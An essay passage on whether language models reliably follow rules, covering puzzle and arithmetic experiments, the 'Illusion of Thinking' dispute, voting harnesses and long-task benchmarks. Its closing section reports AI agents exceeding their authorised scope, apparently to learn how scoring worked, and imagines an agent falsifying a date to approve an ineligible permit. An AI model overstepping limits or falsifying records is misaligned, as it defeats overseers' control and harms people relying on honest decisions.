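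Soon after GPT-5's release in 2025, Marcus similarly reported that the model still struggled to follow the rules of chess, which are explained in many books.

Barman and colleagues separated the abilities more carefully. They gave models a short word problem, such as one about a woman who collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write a general formula, here (a − b − c)d, and then apply it to a second problem with the same structure but a different story and numbers. The study used 214 pairs of problems. The results for two models from 2025 are below.

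| Task | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the new problem directly | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| Solving it with the formula from the old problem | 86.9% | 72.0% |
| The same, with the numbers on an extended scale | 43.5% | 30.4% |

The two models were almost equal at solving problems directly, but the larger one was much better at using its own formula. Even so, after writing the correct formula for 191 problems, Qwen3-32B applied it correctly to 181 of them with ordinary numbers but to only 90 on the extended scale. Many people would also make mistakes multiplying awkward numbers without a calculator, and we would not usually say that they had failed to understand the formula.

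### How small errors add up

The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test of applying a rule many times. It has three pegs and a stack of disks that get smaller toward the top. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves without changing the rules.

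If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it completes all N moves with probability p^N. Ten disks require 1,023 moves, which gives these probabilities.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 4% |

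A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves will therefore usually fail at ten disks, as would a person with the same error rate. The failure looks like a sudden collapse on a graph of success against puzzle size, although the model is as accurate on the last move as on the first.

Both assumptions affect the result. If the model notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and its chance of finishing the ten-disk puzzle rises from 36% to 90%. Meeting the verification criterion can therefore help a model meet the rule-following criterion. But a mistake may make further mistakes more likely, because the model continues from a record that is already wrong.

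Barman and colleagues gave models a procedure for adding two numbers one column at a time, from the right, and asked for every intermediate state as well as the total. Qwen3-32B's success rate fell from 90% with five-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero.

If the chance of an error is the same in every column, a model that gets 90% of five-digit sums right should get 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of 35-digit sums right, because the longer sums have seven times as many columns. Qwen's 39% is only a little lower, and with 100 sums at each length, some of the difference could be chance. A constant error rate per column could therefore explain most of its decline. The same calculation predicts about 25% for Llama, but it got none right. Its accuracy per column must have fallen sharply as the numbers grew, and it was the only model that clearly behaved like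 someone whose rule stops working for large numbers.

Even correct answers did not show that a model had used the procedure. Qwen got 90 five-digit sums right but listed the intermediate states correctly for only 24 of them. It presumably found many of the other answers in another way, which would satisfy the behavioural reading of the rule-following criterion but not the process reading. Barman and colleagues tested ten models, none of them a leading system of 2026, and acknowledge that tools might improve the results.

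### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The Tower of Hanoi became the centre of an argument in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It was one of four puzzles they used to test models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They could increase the size of each puzzle without changing its rules.

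| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents, never leaving an actor with another's agent unless their own is present | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks world | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

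Each model's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. The models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less as the puzzles approached that size, even though the models were well short of their output limit. When given the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping, the models still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because carrying out a given procedure should be much easier than discovering one.

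Claude's failures are also hard to explain by a fixed error rate per move. It made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks. It almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but could not solve the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few larger river crossings in training.

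Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, made three objections:

- A long list of moves may exceed the amount of text a model can produce. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. In another person's replication, a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long.
- The river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so the test marked models as wrong for failing to do something impossible.
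- When asked for a program instead of a list of moves, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks.

The objection about river crossings is clearly right, but it doesn't explain the failure with three pairs, a puzzle that has a solution. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, and the length limit doesn't explain this either, because eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit. He suggests that the models stopped early by choice, which could account for an incomplete list but not for the illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues recorded.

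The program shows that the models could state the procedure, not that they could follow it through thousands of moves. They may also have memorised the standard solution, which is a common programming exercise, and Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. Still, writing a program is a sensible way to solve the puzzle, and an employer would prefer it to a written-out list of 32,767 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the explanation based on length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still ran into trouble at about eight disks. When two copies took turns, they struggled with as few as four. They mostly followed the puzzle's rules but moved disks back and forth without solving it.

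The same team repeated the river crossings using only solvable versions. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can require 200 moves, but had great difficulty with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The smaller boat leaves very few safe sequences, so the model had to search for one instead of repeating a simple pattern. This search, rather than the number of moves, evidently made the puzzle hard. A test of rule-following should therefore make the task longer while keeping the search easy.

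### Splitting the task and voting

*LEAD* (2026) puts the best strategy in the prompt, so the model has to carry it out but not find it. One of the methods it examines also divides the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping into single moves. At each step, the model is given the current position, without any earlier moves or reasoning, and has to produce one move and the resulting position. This prevents a long record from causing mistakes, but if the model writes down the wrong position, the next step starts from that error.

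Voting can reduce that risk. Suppose a model is right 99.9% of the time on each move, and the harness runs every move three times and takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, at least two of the three runs will be wrong on only about three moves in a million. The chance of finishing the ten-disk puzzle then rises from 36% to 99.7%. The table extends this calculation to 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

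| Runs per move | Chance of a wrong majority on one move | Chance of finishing 20 disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Almost 0 |
| 3 | About 3 in a million | 4% |
| 5 | About 1 in 100 million | 99% |

These are calculations, not experimental results, and they depend heavily on the runs making errors independently, since voting can't remove a mistake that every run makes. Someone also has to divide the task into small steps with definite answers. This is possible for moving a stack of disks, but it's harder to see what the steps would be in judging whether an applicant has a "genuine need" for a parking permit.

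The calculations do show that an unreliable component can be part of a system that rarely makes mistakes. Offices use a similar approach when they require two people to approve a payment. An unreliable component therefore does not prove that the whole system fails to follow the rule.

### How the models of 2026 do on long tasks

The puzzle experiments tested models from 2025, and newer systems have improved a great deal. With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to infer each game's rules and apply them over many moves. This is strong evidence that it can infer and follow fixed rules in small environments.

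Results on longer and more realistic computer work are weaker. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives agents 77 long tasks, some of which involve reconstructing software. GPT-6 Astra came first, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 32 tasks (41.6%), and Kimi K3, which completed 17 (22.1%). In the first 40 steps of long reconstruction runs, 28% of Astra's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* concludes that carrying out long tasks remains a central difficulty for the best models.

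*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, shows that models finish a smaller share of longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10% of tasks that would take 137–163 minutes. With credit for partial progress, both models scored about 49% overall, so they often did much of a task without completing it. Astra's later result is an overall score, so it doesn't show how much success still declines with task length.

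An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule, for example by misreading the screen or not knowing how a program works. So these benchmarks show that long tasks are still difficult for agents, but they can't show how much of the difficulty comes from applying known rules inconsistently.

### Why one success is not enough

Consistency is easier to measure if testers repeat the same case. Two hypothetical models each handle 80% of applications correctly on average. Model A has an 80% chance of success on every application, while Model B always succeeds on 80% of them and always fails on the rest. The table shows the share of applications that each model handles correctly on all k attempts.

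| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 41% | 80% |
| 8 | 17% | 80% |

Success on all k attempts is a stricter measure because a case counts as failed if any attempt fails. A model that succeeds 95% of the time on every case will get only 66% of cases right eight times in a row. This measure is often more relevant to a company than the average, because a customer who asks for the same refund on Monday and Tuesday should get the same decision, and so should two customers in the same position.

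Model A can apply the rule but does so unreliably, while Model B always follows a different rule, like a person who means quus. Model B may be easier to manage, because once a supervisor has identified the cases it gets wrong, a person can handle those. An average score can't distinguish the two faults, so a full test of rule-following has to repeat the same cases to check consistency and include cases where the intended rule and its rivals give different answers.

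Written policies need this kind of test. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) illustrates that the same set of logical rules can serve as an abstract puzzle or as a company policy. Obeying the policy therefore requires some of the same skill as solving the puzzle, but the errors have different consequences. Rhodes used the example of a rule against recording consent that a customer never gave. A credit agent that obeyed this rule in 99% of the cases where it applies would still falsify ten of every thousand such records. Most people would call that unacceptable in a human employee, even one who could recite the policy perfectly.

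### Astra's symbolic models

Astra's best results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the process reading because Astra wrote down the rules it had inferred. ARC Prize found that it described objects, their interactions and its plans in its own shorthand. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists in order the planned changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize calls this description a symbolic world model, meaning a representation of how the game works in explicit symbols and rules.

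Astra went further in a separate trial, with a harness called PRO-LONG that let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards and patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, then others for combat and patrol movements. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. ARC Prize warns that these results are not comparable with those of its human participants, who had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

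When Astra acts on the output of such a program, the written rule helps to produce the move, as the process reading requires. The program will also apply the rule the same way on every turn. This is much better evidence of rule-following than notes alone, since a model can write down a rule and then ignore it. The program could still contain the wrong rule. Patrols that had turned left at every corner so far might turn right on the next level, so the comparison with the screen is important.

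Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs to combine symbolic models of this kind with neural networks, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. gleem's Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces his first reaction to Astra. He called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly created and used symbolic world models, but said the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and described his whole assessment as very tentative.

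Astra's behaviour does support the claim that symbolic models are useful. Astra also worked out what it needed for each game, which comes close to what Marcus had asked for earlier in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. He praised a neurosymbolic system but pointed out that its designers had built it for one purpose, and said he wanted a general system that could work out what it needed for each occasion.

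The results are less useful for deciding how to build such systems. If engineers gave Astra special machinery for handling symbols, the results support the view that neural networks need it. But if Astra learned to handle symbols from training on text and code, they support people who expected large networks to learn such methods by themselves. Marcus complained that little was known about how Astra works.

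### When another goal gets in the way

A system that can state a rule, infer it and apply it repeatedly may still break it to achieve something else. AI agents exceeded their authorised scope several times in 2026. METR believes the agents in the Hugging Face attack were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, which suggests that they were pursuing a competing goal rather than failing to understand a limit.

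Other cases are harder to classify. Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to preregister its methods, but it did not. It may have misunderstood what preregistration requires, lost track of the instruction during a long project, or put finishing the paper ahead of preregistering, and the result is consistent with all three.

An experiment could help separate mistakes caused by inability from those caused by a competing goal by changing the incentive and leaving the rule alone. Suppose an agent processes applications for parking permits, which require six months' residence in the town, and wrongly approves 2% of applicants who have lived there for less time. If the error rate stays at 2% when the agent is also told to issue as many permits as possible, the mistakes probably come from inability. If it rises to 15%, the new goal probably caused most of them. Testers should also look at how the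 agent breaks the rule. An agent that changes a date so that a five-month resident appears to qualify has shown that it can tell what the rule requires.

Both kinds of failure count against a system on the behavioural reading, but they matter differently for general intelligence. An accountant who falsifies a tax return is dishonest but may understand tax law very well. Similarly, a deliberate breach is a strong reason not to trust an agent with the job, but a weak reason to deny that it is AGI, unless the definition includes reliability, as Marcus's does. An agent that breaks the rule because it lost track of it after a few hundred steps lacks an ability that most definitions require, at least for long work.
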